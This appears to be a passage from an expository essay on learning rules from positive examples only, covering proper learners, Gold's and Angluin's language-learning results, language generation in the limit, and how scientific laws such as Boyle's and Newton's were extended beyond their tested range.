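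Rectangles meet both of Natarajan's conditions, but many other natural families of rules do not. Suppose a doctor takes a weighted sum of a patient's insulin and cholesterol levels and calls the patient healthy if the sum is below a threshold. The healthy levels then form a half-plane, the region on one side of a straight line. The learner knows neither the weights nor the threshold, so any half-plane could be the rule.

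The closure of a sample is now its convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the dots. For any point outside the hull, a straight line can separate that point from all the dots, so some half-plane that fits the sample excludes the point. The hull of three healthy people is usually a triangle, which is not a half-plane. A learner that has to output a half-plane must therefore include an unlimited area outside the hull, and any point in that area might be unhealthy.

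Outputting the convex hull does not solve the problem. Suppose 1,000 possible patients are evenly spaced around a circle on the chart, so that a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999. Exactly one patient is ill and makes half of all visits to the clinic, and the other half are spread evenly over the rest. A learner that has seen 20 different healthy patients cannot tell which of the remaining 980 is ill. If it accepts all 980, it is wrong about the half of visits made by the ill patient. If it rejects them all, as the convex hull does, it is wrong about 49% of visits. Accepting only some of them gives about the same error on average. With enough examples the learner would eventually see every healthy patient, but the same problem would return with more patients on the circle.

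Half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3, so they are easy to learn from positive and negative examples together, but they are impossible to learn from positive examples alone if the guarantee has to hold for every distribution. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, describe the classical theory as largely negative because almost no interesting family of rules is learnable from positive examples alone.

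### When the learner has to output one of the candidates

If a learner may output any overlap of candidates, its output stays narrow but may not be simple. The convex hull of a thousand points can have dozens of corners, and a list of corners is a much longer description than a single line. This is a good reason to want the output to be one of the candidates. Theorists call a learner "proper" if its output is always a candidate.

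For learners without this restriction, the answer has been known since 1989 and appears as a textbook exercise. Learning from positive examples is possible exactly when the overlaps of finitely many candidates have a finite VC dimension, and the closure algorithm then does it. The corresponding question for proper learners stayed open until Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, answered it. In their setting the learner sees a random sample of positive cases, but its error counts over all cases, positive and negative. The number of examples it needs may depend on the accuracy and confidence required, but not on the true rule or the distribution. (The theory of learning in the limit, which concerns grammars in the next section, drops this last requirement.)

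A proper learner fails even on a family with two rules and three possible cases. Suppose one rule includes 0 and 1, the other includes 0 and 2, and the learner has seen only zeros. The closure, the set containing only 0, would be a safe answer, but the learner cannot choose it because it is not one of the two rules. If the learner picks the first rule, the truth may be the second, and half of all cases may be 1s, which the first rule wrongly includes. If it picks the second, the same problem may arise with 2s. Tossing a coin does not help enough, because one of the two wrong numbers will still be included at least half the time.

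With more candidates, a random choice can work. For example, the family might contain {1}, {2}, and every set {1, 2, i} where i is 3 or more. If a learner has seen only 1s and 2s, and plenty of each, the closure is {1, 2}. This is again not a candidate, so the learner has to add a third number, which may be wrong. If it picks this number at random from a thousand, each wrong number has only a one in a thousand chance of being chosen. On average, then, false positives make up at most a thousandth of all cases.

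Ben-David and colleagues turned this trick into a general condition, which they call uniform exterior separability. For every η > 0, there must be a number M, which may depend on η but not on the sample, such that every finite non-empty sample covered by at least one candidate has a list of M fitting rules in which each case outside the closure belongs to at most a fraction η of the rules. They proved that a family is properly learnable from positive examples if and only if it meets this condition and has a finite VC dimension. The learner draws a rule at random from the list. The finite VC dimension limits how many positive cases the chosen rule misses, and the condition limits how many negative cases it includes.

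The result disproved Natarajan's conjecture that the closure would still need to be a candidate even if the learner could make a few false positives. The family of sets {1, 2, i} is a counterexample.

The sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 500} both have three members, so size cannot decide between them. The learner's unpredictability protects it only if nobody can see its choice before deciding which cases to show it. A later section covers classifiers whose inputs can change in response to them.

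Fitting the data is not enough either. In ordinary learning from positive and negative examples, any procedure that outputs a fitting candidate will succeed if the VC dimension is finite. For the family just described, Ben-David and colleagues proved that every deterministic procedure of this kind fails when given only positive examples. Suppose the sample contains a single 1 and otherwise only 2s. A procedure that fits every example and always gives the same answer to the same sample will output {1, 2, a} for some fixed a. Now suppose the true set is {1, 2, a + 1}, half of all cases are a, and 1s are just rare enough that a sample contains one on average. About 37% of samples will then contain exactly one 1, and on each of these the procedure will misclassify the half of all cases that are a.

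A deterministic learner can still succeed on this family if it is allowed to ignore examples. If 1s are very rare in the sample, it outputs {2}, which contradicts those 1s but adds little error because they are so rare. If both numbers are common, it counts the 1s and uses the count as the third number. The count varies unpredictably from one sample to the next, so it can replace a random draw.

Sometimes the data contain no randomness that a deterministic learner could use in place of coin tosses. If every candidate consists of 1 and one other number, for example, the learner may see only 1s. A deterministic learner must then always add the same second number, so only a learner that can toss coins can succeed.

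### A question that the usual axioms leave open

Deterministic learners therefore need a third condition, that the closure of any single case is itself a candidate. Later in 2026, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra showed in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that whether the three conditions are enough depends on how many possible cases there are. They are enough if the cases can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as can any measurements recorded to a finite number of decimal places. They are also enough for somewhat larger infinite collections, but not for extremely large ones.

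In between, the answer can depend on the axioms of mathematics. The proof uses an infinite set A and infinitely many extra cases called markers. The candidates are all the single cases and every set made up of A and one marker. After two different examples from A, the closure is A itself, which is not a candidate. The learner must either choose a single case and miss almost everything, or add a marker that may be wrong. A deterministic learner can keep the risk low only if its choice of marker varies enough from sample to sample.

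This is possible if A is no larger than the set of real numbers. The learner can place the examples on a line, cut the line at a fraction with enough examples on each side, and use the cut and the number of examples below it to determine the marker. If A is much larger, a theorem of Paul Erdős and Richard Rado implies that, for any deterministic learner and any sample size, A has an infinite subset on which the learner makes the same choice for every sample without repeats, and a suitable distribution on that subset makes the choice wrong.

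Ben-David and colleagues then gave A the size ℵ_ω, the smallest infinity larger than each of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, do not settle whether there are more than ℵ_ω real numbers. In some mathematical universes that obey the axioms, there are more, and a deterministic learner exists, but in others A is large enough for the Erdős–Rado argument, and no such learner exists.

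If ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute that this particular family has a deterministic proper learner. ZFC does prove that the family, whose VC dimension is 2, has a randomised proper learner. The result does not depend on computing power, because "learner" here means any function from samples to rules, including functions that no computer could calculate. It matters mainly to theorists, since no practical learning problem has anywhere near ℵ_ω possible cases. The result rules out characterising deterministic learners by any quantity that, like the VC dimension, can always be shown to be at least a given size using a finite number of cases and rules.

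### Finding out more about the negative cases

Learners do better if they can find out something about the cases missing from the sample. In the circle example, a list of recent clinic visits without diagnoses would be enough, because about half the entries would be for the same patient, who never appears among the healthy examples.

Lee and colleagues showed that learning can still work when such a list is quite inaccurate. They gave the learner unlabelled cases from a reference distribution and assumed that no group of cases is much more common in reality than in the reference. This holds, for example, if half the list consists of real visits and the other half is arbitrary. Under this assumption, every family with a finite VC dimension is learnable, including half-planes. In the simplest version, the number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension and with the inverse square of the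 allowed error.

Picking any rule that fits the positive examples still fails, because a rule that includes everything fits them. Lee and colleagues' algorithm instead repeatedly solves a constrained optimisation problem, and its output may be a rule that is not among the candidates. This freedom is necessary because, if the candidates are {0, 1} and {0, 2} and the reference list has equal numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s, the learner cannot use the list to tell which rule is true. The only safe answer is then {0}, which is neither candidate.

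The learner can also ask questions, as Valiant originally allowed. Hanneke and colleagues proved that this makes half-planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents learnable with no false positives. Questions about faraway points are especially useful. A line that cuts off a single patient on the circle also cuts off almost half of the points at a great distance, so asking about a few distant points reveals roughly where the line runs.

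But questions do not make every family learnable. Suppose the candidates are "all whole numbers" and, for each number, "all whole numbers except this one". This family has VC dimension 1, yet Hanneke and colleagues' results show that no learner can succeed on it without risking a false positive. Each question checks only one number, and any number the learner has neither seen nor asked about may be the exception.

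## A grammar learned from correct sentences only

A child learning English hears "He's taller than she is" and many other sentences in which "is" is shortened to "'s". The child might conclude that "is" can always be shortened, although nobody says "He is taller than she's". No correct sentence would contradict this rule, because it allows every correct contraction. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) uses this example to introduce an old puzzle about how children learn to speak. Children can discover that their grammar is too restrictive when they hear a sentence it forbids, but correct sentences alone can't show them that it allows too much. A listener's baffled look might reveal the mistake. However, children seem to learn without relying on such corrections, though researchers dispute how much correction they get.

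### Gold's game

In 1967 E. Mark Gold turned the puzzle into a mathematical game. A language is a set of sentences, and the learner knows a collection of languages that includes the speaker's. The speaker utters sentences of that language one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence appears at least once. After each sentence the learner guesses a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes, though it need not know when it has reached that point. The number of sentences it needs may depend on the language and the speaker's order, so this requirement is more lenient than those in the previous section.

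Gold proved that no learner given only correct sentences can succeed on every language in a collection that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. For example, the sentences "It is cold", "It is very cold", "It is very very cold" and so on form an infinite language if any number of "very"s is allowed, and a different finite language for each limit on that number. A learner that always guesses the lowest limit consistent with what it has heard will get every finite language right, but it will never guess the infinite one. A learner that guesses the infinite language after hearing six "very"s will be wrong if the limit is six.

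The speaker can defeat every other strategy too. It starts with the sentences that have at most one "very" and repeats them until the learner guesses that the limit is one. Then it adds the sentence with two and repeats all three until the learner guesses two, and so on. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, it has failed to learn a finite language. If it always makes the expected guess, the speaker eventually uses every number of "very"s, so the language is the infinite one, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on that language.

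The same argument works for any endless chain of growing languages plus the language that combines them all, so it covers the regular and the context-free languages, two standard families in computer science. Counterexamples would remove the difficulty in the "very" case. The learner could guess the infinite language until someone told it that a particular sentence was wrong, then guess that the limit was the highest number of "very"s it had heard in a correct sentence.

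*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) corrects several misreadings of the theorem. Any single language is trivially learnable, by a learner that always guesses that language, so some writers were wrong to conclude that certain languages are too complex to learn. Whether a collection of languages is learnable depends on how they are related to each other. The proof applies to every possible way of getting from sentences to guesses, including biased ones, so others were wrong to think that children escape the theorem because they have biases. Preferring simple grammars, narrow ones, or any mixture of the two does not help if the collection contains a chain like the one above. Restricting the collection can help, and applying the theorem to children requires knowing whether the possible human languages contain such a chain.

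### Tell-tale sentences

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which collections of languages a learner can learn. Each language in the collection must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its sentences that no smaller language in the collection contains in full. ("Smaller" means lying entirely inside the first language.) Once the learner has heard the whole tell-tale, it can guess that language without risking a guess that is too large.

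In the example, the tell-tale for the language with a limit of n "very"s is the sentence with n "very"s. The infinite language has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its sentences has a longest one, and the finite language with that limit contains the whole set. The collection is learnable if the infinite language is removed.

Angluin's learner goes through a numbered list of the languages and guesses the first one that contains every sentence heard so far and whose tell-tale has been heard in full. If it settles on a guess, the true language must lie inside the guessed language and contain that language's tell-tale, so the guess is correct. If the learner is a computer program, it also needs a procedure for listing the sentences in each tell-tale, but the procedure need not indicate when a tell-tale is complete.

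A small change in what a grammar allows can decide whether tell-tales exist. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes one of Angluin's examples, in which each language is a pattern of letters with some parts marked as repeatable. If a repeatable part has to occur at least once, each string belongs to only finitely many of the languages, and the collection is learnable. If a repeatable part can also be left out, the string "a" fits "a, then any number of b's", "a, then any number of bb's" and infinitely many other patterns. That collection is not learnable when the alphabet has two or more letters.

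### Guessing the smallest language that fits

Linguists including Robert Berwick and Kenneth Wexler proposed the subset principle, which tells the learner to guess the smallest language in the collection that contains every sentence heard so far. The learner will discover that a guess is too small on hearing a sentence it forbids, but may never discover that a guess is too large. Under this principle, the learner uses only narrowness to choose among the languages that fit.

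The principle gives a single answer if the closure of the sentences heard is in the collection, as it always was for rectangles. In other collections there may be several smallest languages. Suppose two dialects allow "give it to me", but one also allows "give it me" and the other "give me it". Neither dialect contains the other, so a learner that has heard only "give it to me" has to pick one. In Gold's game the learner can correct a wrong choice, because the speaker will eventually use the sentence that the wrong dialect forbids.

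There may also be no smallest language that fits the sentences heard so far. For example, language n could allow "It is cold" and every version of it with n or more "very"s before "cold". If the learner has heard only "It is cold", all these languages fit, and each contains the next, so there is always a smaller one.

Guessing the smallest language that fits the sentences heard so far may fail, even when there always is one. In Gold's collection of all finite languages and one infinite language, the smallest fit is always just the set of sentences heard so far, so the learner never guesses the infinite language.

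Another obstacle is that the learner may be unable to compute the smallest language. A learner is called conservative if it changes its guess only when a new sentence contradicts that guess. Such a learner must never guess too large a language, because no correct sentence would then contradict its guess. Lange and Zeugmann proved that some collections are learnable, but not by any conservative computer program. In their example, each sentence of language k consists of k a's followed by any number of b's. If computer program number k eventually stops when given the input k, the collection also contains finite versions of language k, with limits on the number of b's ranging up to the number of steps the program took.

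Suppose the learner has heard k a's followed by up to ten b's. If program k will stop after ten or more steps, a finite version of the language fits. Otherwise, only the unlimited language fits. A conservative learner would have to know which case holds before guessing the unlimited language, and no program can determine this for every k. A bolder learner succeeds by guessing the unlimited language, running program k in the background, and switching to the smallest finite version that fits if the program stops late enough. Over-general guesses are therefore sometimes unavoidable, though here the learner can correct them by calculation, without a counterexample.

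### A learner that predicts what comes next

In 2007 the cognitive scientist Nick Chater and the computer scientist Paul Vitányi argued that an ideal learner guided by simplicity could learn a language from correct sentences alone. The learner judges a grammar by the length of Wallace and Georgeff's two-part message, in which the theory is the grammar with its probabilities and the data are the sentences heard. Hsu and colleagues review this work.

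Suppose that stating the restriction on "she's" takes 40 bits, and that the general grammar assigns a probability of one half to a contraction in places where speakers never contract. Each time a speaker says "is" in full in such a place, encoding the sentence takes one more bit with the general grammar than with the restricted one. After 40 such sentences, the restriction has saved as many bits as it took to state. If the general grammar assigned a contraction a probability of only one in ten, the restriction would save 0.15 bits per sentence, and saving 40 bits would take about 260 sentences.

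Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner considers every computer program that might have produced what it hears, giving shorter programs more weight. At each word, it assigns some probability to ungrammatical continuations. They proved that the expected total of these probabilities, over an endless stream of words, is at most K/ln 2, or about 1.44K. Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces sentences with the same probabilities as the speakers do. If K were a million, the expected average probability given to ungrammatical continuations over the first 100 million words would be below 1.5%. The learner never rules out a correct sentence completely, and a similar bound limits how often it badly underestimates the probability of a correct word.

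The proof assumes that the speakers' sentences come from a probabilistic process that some computer program could carry out. This is much weaker than assuming that examples are random and independent, as the size principle and Muggleton's proof do, because each sentence may depend on earlier ones and the speakers may even switch languages partway through. But it still ensures a pattern stable enough for the absence of an expected sentence to count as evidence, which Gold's speaker does not have to provide.

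Chater and Vitányi also replaced Gold's goal of identifying the right language with predicting well. Hsu and colleagues do not claim that such a learner recovers the speakers' grammar. If a speaker never says "very" six times in a row in a million sentences, a good predictor will give that sequence a low probability, whether or not it is grammatical.

The result is less informative about real children. No computer can do the ideal learner's calculation exactly, and the choice of programming language changes K by a constant that may be large compared with what a child hears. Hsu and Chater used collections of adult speech and writing to estimate how much English a learner would need to learn particular restrictions. Their estimates ranged from a few months' worth to more than a lifetime's.

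### Producing sentences without knowing the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's unrestricted speaker but gave the learner a different task. After each sentence it hears, the learner has to produce a sentence it has not heard. It succeeds if, from some point on, all the sentences it produces are correct, though nobody tells it whether they are. All the languages have to be infinite, since the learner would otherwise run out of new sentences.

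Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of such languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This includes lists for which, by Gold's theorem, no learner can identify the language.

Two simpler strategies fail. A learner could use the first language on the list that fits, but if that language is too large, the learner will keep it forever. The learner could instead produce only sentences from the closure, which are certain to be correct, but the closure may contain nothing new.

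Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a language critical if it fits the sentences heard so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. If the list runs from simplest to most complicated, a critical language is at least as narrow as every simpler one that fits. After hearing t sentences, the algorithm takes the last critical language among the first t on the list and produces the first sentence in that language that it has not heard.

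For a small example, let numbers stand in for sentences, and suppose the list is:

1. all whole numbers from 1 up
2. the multiples of 3
3. the even numbers
4. the powers of two: 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on
5. the powers of two, and 6
6. the powers of two, 6 and 10

Each later language adds the next missing even number. Language 3 is the true one, and the speaker says 6, 12, 2, 4, 8, 10, 14, 16, 18 and then the remaining even numbers in order.

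| Step | Number heard | Last critical language | Number produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | all whole numbers | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 12 | multiples of 3 | 3 (wrong) |
| 3 | 2 | even numbers | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | even numbers | 8 |
| 7 | 14 | even numbers | 16 |
| 8 | 16 | powers of two, 6, 10, 12 and 14 | 32 |
| 16 | 32 | powers of two, and the other even numbers up to 30 | 64 |

At the third step the speaker says 2, which rules out the multiples of 3, and the algorithm makes no mistakes after that. At the eighth step it moves to a language smaller than the true one. The speaker refutes this language by saying 18, but it contains only even numbers, so the number the algorithm produces is still correct.

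The general proof is similar. Any earlier language that does not contain the whole true language lacks some sentence that the speaker will eventually say. Only finitely many languages come earlier on the list, so at some point all of these have been ruled out, and the true language is critical from then on. Every critical language is contained in the critical languages before it, so the last one is either the true language or a part of it.

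No learner can identify the true language from this list. Languages 4, 5, 6 and so on form a growing chain whose union is the even numbers, as in Gold's proof. The algorithm never determines whether the true language is the even numbers or one of the narrower languages, but it doesn't need to, because it can always produce a number that belongs to both.

### The price in breadth

From the eighth step on, the algorithm in the example produces only powers of two, and it will only ever produce 21 of the first million even numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared the early mistakes to hallucination in language models, and the later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a small part of what it could. They left open whether every algorithm that eventually stops making mistakes must become this narrow.

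The first studies found that a learner cannot achieve full breadth in general. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, asked for a learner that could eventually list every remaining sentence of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied similar demands with a speaker who picks sentences at random.

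Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked that the learner produce a fraction of the language instead. They put the language's sentences in a fixed order and measured the share of the first N that the learner ever produces, as N grows. The original algorithm can end up with a share of zero, as it does with the even numbers. They found another algorithm that always achieves at least some fixed positive share. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they showed that the best possible share is one half. Even a learner that knows the language cannot guarantee more if it produces one sentence for each one it hears. If the speaker says 2, the learner produces 4, the speaker says 6, the learner produces 8, and so on, the learner produces half the even numbers.

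The loss of breadth in the example was therefore a weakness of the algorithm, at least by this measure. But Kleinberg and Wei showed that a learner that guesses languages inside the true one cannot always avoid narrow guesses. It can keep returning to guesses that cover almost the whole language, but on some lists it must also keep making guesses that cover almost none of it.

The measure also depends on the order of the sentences. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) points out that this order determines which sentences count as important. A learner could produce half the language by this measure and still neglect whole topics. Kleinberg and Wei therefore introduced a stricter test in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), which requires good coverage in every large enough region of the language. No learner that eventually stops making mistakes can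 always pass this test, because some lists force it to leave larger and larger regions almost empty.

The best achievable local coverage depends on the list of candidate languages. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, calculated it for sentences arranged along a line and showed that it can be anything from zero to one half. In that setting, a single learner can reach the best value for every language on the list. But when sentences are points in a space of two or more dimensions, which is closer to how language models represent text, doing as well as possible on one language can mean doing worse on another, so the learner's designer has to decide which languages matter more.

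Other researchers have asked what a learner gains if it is allowed to keep making mistakes. According to *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), a learner that must achieve breadth in good time, not just eventually, has to make some errors, but they can be rare. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) used the older measure, which has no time requirement, and found lists on which a higher error rate gives no extra breadth. It left open whether a higher rate helps on any other lists.

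## Scientific laws outside their tested range: the case for generalising far

Generalising far looks much less reckless when people can test the generalisation. A physicist can discover that a law claims too much by measuring whether a gas at a new pressure behaves as the law predicts, whereas a child who hears only correct sentences may never discover that a grammar allows too much. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation applies to every body in the universe, though people have observed only a tiny fraction of them. A learner that accepted only explanations limited to cases much like its examples would have rejected this law. In science, people seem to want explanations that fit, are simple and reach as far as possible, which is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Turner asked for.

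### Two laws that went beyond their evidence

In 1662 Robert Boyle published measurements of air trapped in a bent glass tube and squeezed with mercury. From one atmosphere up to four, the pressure times the volume stayed constant to within about 1%. Boyle's law, PV = k, extends this to all pressures at a fixed temperature. At 0 °C and 1,000 atmospheres, nitrogen has about twice the volume that the law predicts, mainly because its molecules take up space themselves and resist further squeezing. The predicted volume would make the gas about one and a half times as dense as liquid nitrogen.

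Newton's law of gravity generalised far better. A stone dropped near the ground falls 4.9 metres in the first second. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration should be 3,600 times smaller, so it should fall (curve away from a straight line) by 4.9 metres in a minute. Calculating the fall from the size of the Moon's orbit and its 27.3-day period gives the same figure.

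The law also worked for the planets, with one apparent exception. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated position by as much as a thirtieth of a degree. Astronomers looked for an unseen planet that might be pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. The philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian point out in *The Web of Belief* (1978) that astronomers could instead have exempted Uranus from the law as a special case. That would have limited the law to the cases where it had already worked, and delayed the discovery.

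Mercury was a real exception. The long axis of its orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's law predicts, even allowing for the pull of the other planets. At that rate the error would take three million years to add up to a full circle. Astronomers again searched for an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, but it did not exist. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the 43 arcseconds in 1915.

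Boyle could not have told from his measurements that his law would be wrong by a factor of two at 250 times the highest pressure he had tried. Nor could astronomers have told from the Moon's orbit where Newton's law of gravitation would fail. The error showed up in the orbit of Mercury, the planet closest to the Sun, even though Neptune is more than 11,000 times as far from the Sun as the Moon is from the Earth. A cautious astronomer who trusted the law only at distances fairly close to the Moon's would have stopped trusting it for Neptune before Mercury.

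### Laws that rule out more

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), defended bold laws because they are easier to refute. He compared four possible laws. The first is that all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles, and the second is that all planets do. The third and fourth are the same with ellipses in place of circles. The first implies the other three, because planets are heavenly bodies and a circle is a kind of ellipse, so any observation that refutes one of the others also refutes the first. Popper called a law more universal if it applies to more things, and more precise if it allows fewer outcomes for each of them. A law with more of either quality rules out more possible observations, and so has more of what he called content.

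A law can therefore be narrow because it covers few conditions or because it allows few readings. Suppose a laboratory measures pressure in whole atmospheres from 1 to 1,000 and volume on a scale with 1,000 marks, which makes a million possible readings. For a given sample of gas, Boyle's law allows one volume at each pressure, or 1,000 readings. If we restrict the law to pressures up to 4 atmospheres, it allows four readings in that range and all 996,000 at higher pressures. The restricted law covers fewer pressures but allows almost a thousand times as many readings. It leaves the volume at 5 atmospheres unknown, whereas the narrow rules in the number puzzle excluded every number outside their range.

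Popper's criterion favours narrowness in the original sense for the program that prints numbers, because the claim that it prints only odd numbers from 3 to 19 rules out more than the claim that it prints only odd numbers.

Popper went on to identify simplicity with ease of refutation. A law with fewer adjustable numbers takes fewer observations to refute. Any three points that are not in a line lie on some circle, so it takes at least four observations to refute the claim that an orbit is a circle. For an ellipse it takes at least six. Two measurements can refute Boyle's law, whose only adjustable number is k. Johannes van der Waals's later version adds two more, one for the size of the molecules and one for the attraction between them, so it takes at least four measurements to refute.

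Popper thought that Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses, succeeded partly because he started with circles. The hypothesis of circular orbits was precise enough that observations could clearly refute it, and the failed attempt gave Kepler approximations to work from.

This account seems to contradict the code lengths used earlier, which made simpler rules more probable. Popper knew that he disagreed with Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch on this point. They had already proposed measuring a law's simplicity by how few adjustable numbers it has, but they gave simpler laws a higher prior probability, whereas he gave them a lower one.

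Popper must be right when one law implies another. If circles count as ellipses, "all orbits are circles" cannot be more probable than "all orbits are ellipses". But neither "circle" nor "ellipse that is not a circle" implies the other, and probability theory allows us to give the circle a higher probability. We can consistently treat the simpler of two rival laws as more probable and still accept that extending a law to more cases never makes it more probable.

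Boyle's law restricted to pressures up to 4 atmospheres is at least as probable as Boyle's law at all pressures, but only because it claims less. High probability can't be the only aim, since the best law would then be one that claimed nothing. Popper valued simple laws because they tell us more and are easier to test.

### Modesty against generality

Quine and Ullian list five virtues that make a hypothesis worth adopting: conservatism, modesty, simplicity, generality and refutability. They give caution a larger place than Popper does. A hypothesis is conservative if accepting it means giving up few existing beliefs. Hypothesis A is more modest than hypothesis B if B implies A but A does not imply B, or if A assumes more ordinary events. When a stranger rings and apologises for dialling the wrong number, the modest guess is that their finger slipped, not that they are a burglar checking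 whether anyone is home.

Boyle's law restricted to pressures up to 4 atmospheres is more modest than the unrestricted law but less general, and *The Web of Belief* acknowledges that these two virtues conflict. But a hypothesis has to cover at least slightly different conditions before anyone can repeat a test of it, because no two runs of an experiment are exactly alike. A version of Boyle's law that applied only to Boyle's own tube on the days he used it would be as useless as the bare list of numbers.

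Quine and Ullian give no formula for weighing one virtue against another. They think we should accept a less modest and less conservative hypothesis when it is much more general and only slightly less simple, or much simpler and no less general. For example, people had good evidence that a thrown ball follows a parabola. Newton's laws imply that it follows one end of a long ellipse whose other end lies beyond the centre of the Earth. Nobody could have seen the difference, and the ellipse is the less modest hypothesis, but accepting it puts balls and planets under the same laws.

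The kinetic theory of gases, which says that a gas consists of moving molecules, also generalised far when physicists proposed it. It explained the behaviour of gases by the general laws of motion. It also helps explain why Boyle's law fails, since the law doesn't account for the room that molecules take up. Physicists could then estimate the pressures at which the law would be unreliable for a particular gas. They could not have done this just by being cautious about going beyond Boyle's original measurements.

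Einstein's work did something similar for Newton's. Quine and Ullian note that the two theories' predictions differ noticeably only in conditions seldom met outside sophisticated experiments. Newton's physics therefore remains usable within known limits, and the centuries of evidence for it also support Einstein's. In both cases, scientists learned the safe range of a law from a more general theory.

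### Green and grue

The advice to stay close to the examples assumes that we can tell which new cases are close. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how strong this assumption is with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the laws "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But emeralds first examined after that date will be green under the first law and blue under the second.

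We cannot choose between the two laws by narrowness. Both apply to every emerald and allow each one exactly one colour, so they are equally universal and equally precise. Comparing the sizes of the classes of green and grue things does not help either. A tray might hold 1,000 stones, of which people will examine 600 before the date, all of them green. If half of the other 400 are green and half are blue, "green" and "grue" each cover 800 stones. If 250 are green and 150 are blue, "green" covers 850 and "grue" covers 750, so a learner that prefers the smaller class will choose "grue". "Green and examined before the date" covers only 600 stones, but it excludes all 400 that have not been examined by then.

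In our language, green seems simpler than grue because the definition of grue mentions a date. But in a language where the basic words are "grue" and "bleen", which means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, speakers would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", and would see green as the contrived colour. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, explains that this symmetry makes the riddle so hard, because any objection to the form of one definition applies equally to the other.

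Norton replies that the symmetry rarely holds once we consider other facts. For instance, emeralds get their colour from traces of chromium or vanadium, and the date someone examines a stone does not change its chemistry. A defender of grue could rewrite the chemistry, and the rest of science, in matching terms, but then the two descriptions might state the same facts in different words. Physicists, for example, can add the same constant to the gravitational potential everywhere without changing the motion of any planet. Norton argues that if the descriptions differ in some way that nobody can express, we should not expect to be able to choose between them by any method of reasoning.

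This reply is convincing, but it depends on knowledge that generalises very far, such as how chromium behaves in crystals that nobody has examined. Goodman's own answer was that people have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none. Either way, a learner needs to know which features matter before it can measure how close a new case is to its examples, and it cannot learn this from the size of a class.

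### Proposing a law and relying on it

A defender of narrow explanations can accept all of this and reply that proposing a far-reaching law differs from relying on it where nobody has tested it. Popper made a similar distinction. In passages collected in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (Frederick, 2020), he says that we should not "rely" on any theory, since none can be shown to be true, but that it is rational to act on the best-tested one. The philosopher Elie Zahar objected that this is not enough for technology, where people need some notion of reliability.

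Popper's advice also gives little help in deciding how far a law applies. In 1662, the claim that Boyle's law holds at all pressures and the claim that it holds up to 4 atmospheres had passed the same tests. Comparing how well each claim had been tested would not have helped an engineer decide whether to trust the law at 1,000 atmospheres.

Frederick also criticises the advice because a scientist who tries to refute the best-tested theory is acting against it. Popper encouraged scientists to do this, so he could not also hold that rationality requires acting on the theory. Galileo, for example, built a telescope although the most advanced optical theory of the time ruled one out. Frederick concludes that it is rational to act either way, which leaves the engineer with even less guidance. But some mistakes do much more harm than others, and Frederick remarks that someone who hopes to refute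 Galileo's law of falling bodies need not do it by jumping out of a tenth-storey window.

Suppose the engineer wants to squeeze 1,000 litres of nitrogen, at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure, into a steel vessel of just over two litres. Boyle's law predicts a pressure of about 480 atmospheres, so the engineer builds the vessel to withstand 700. The actual pressure would be about 1,000. If the engineer fills the vessel slowly from behind a blast wall and watches a gauge, they will see the pressure exceed the prediction in time to stop. Trying the law outside its tested range this way is a low-risk way to find its limits. If a factory fills a thousand such vessels without gauges, it will discover the mistake only when one bursts. The evidence for the law is the same in both cases, but only the engineer with the gauge has good reason to try it so far outside its range.

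A learner with only positive examples is usually in the factory's position, with no gauge to show that its rule covers too much.

Even a visible mistake can take a long time to correct. Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in 1859, 56 years before Einstein explained it. As Quine and Ullian stress, predictions follow from a law only together with many background beliefs, so a failed prediction does not show whether the law or one of those beliefs is wrong. Le Verrier's earlier calculations had led to the discovery of Neptune, the missing planet behind the failed predictions for Uranus, but for Mercury the law itself was wrong. Astronomers could spend decades looking for the proposed planet Vulcan because the discrepancy of 43 arcseconds a century put nobody in danger.

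## A cat classifier: why training on prediction error does not keep the class narrow

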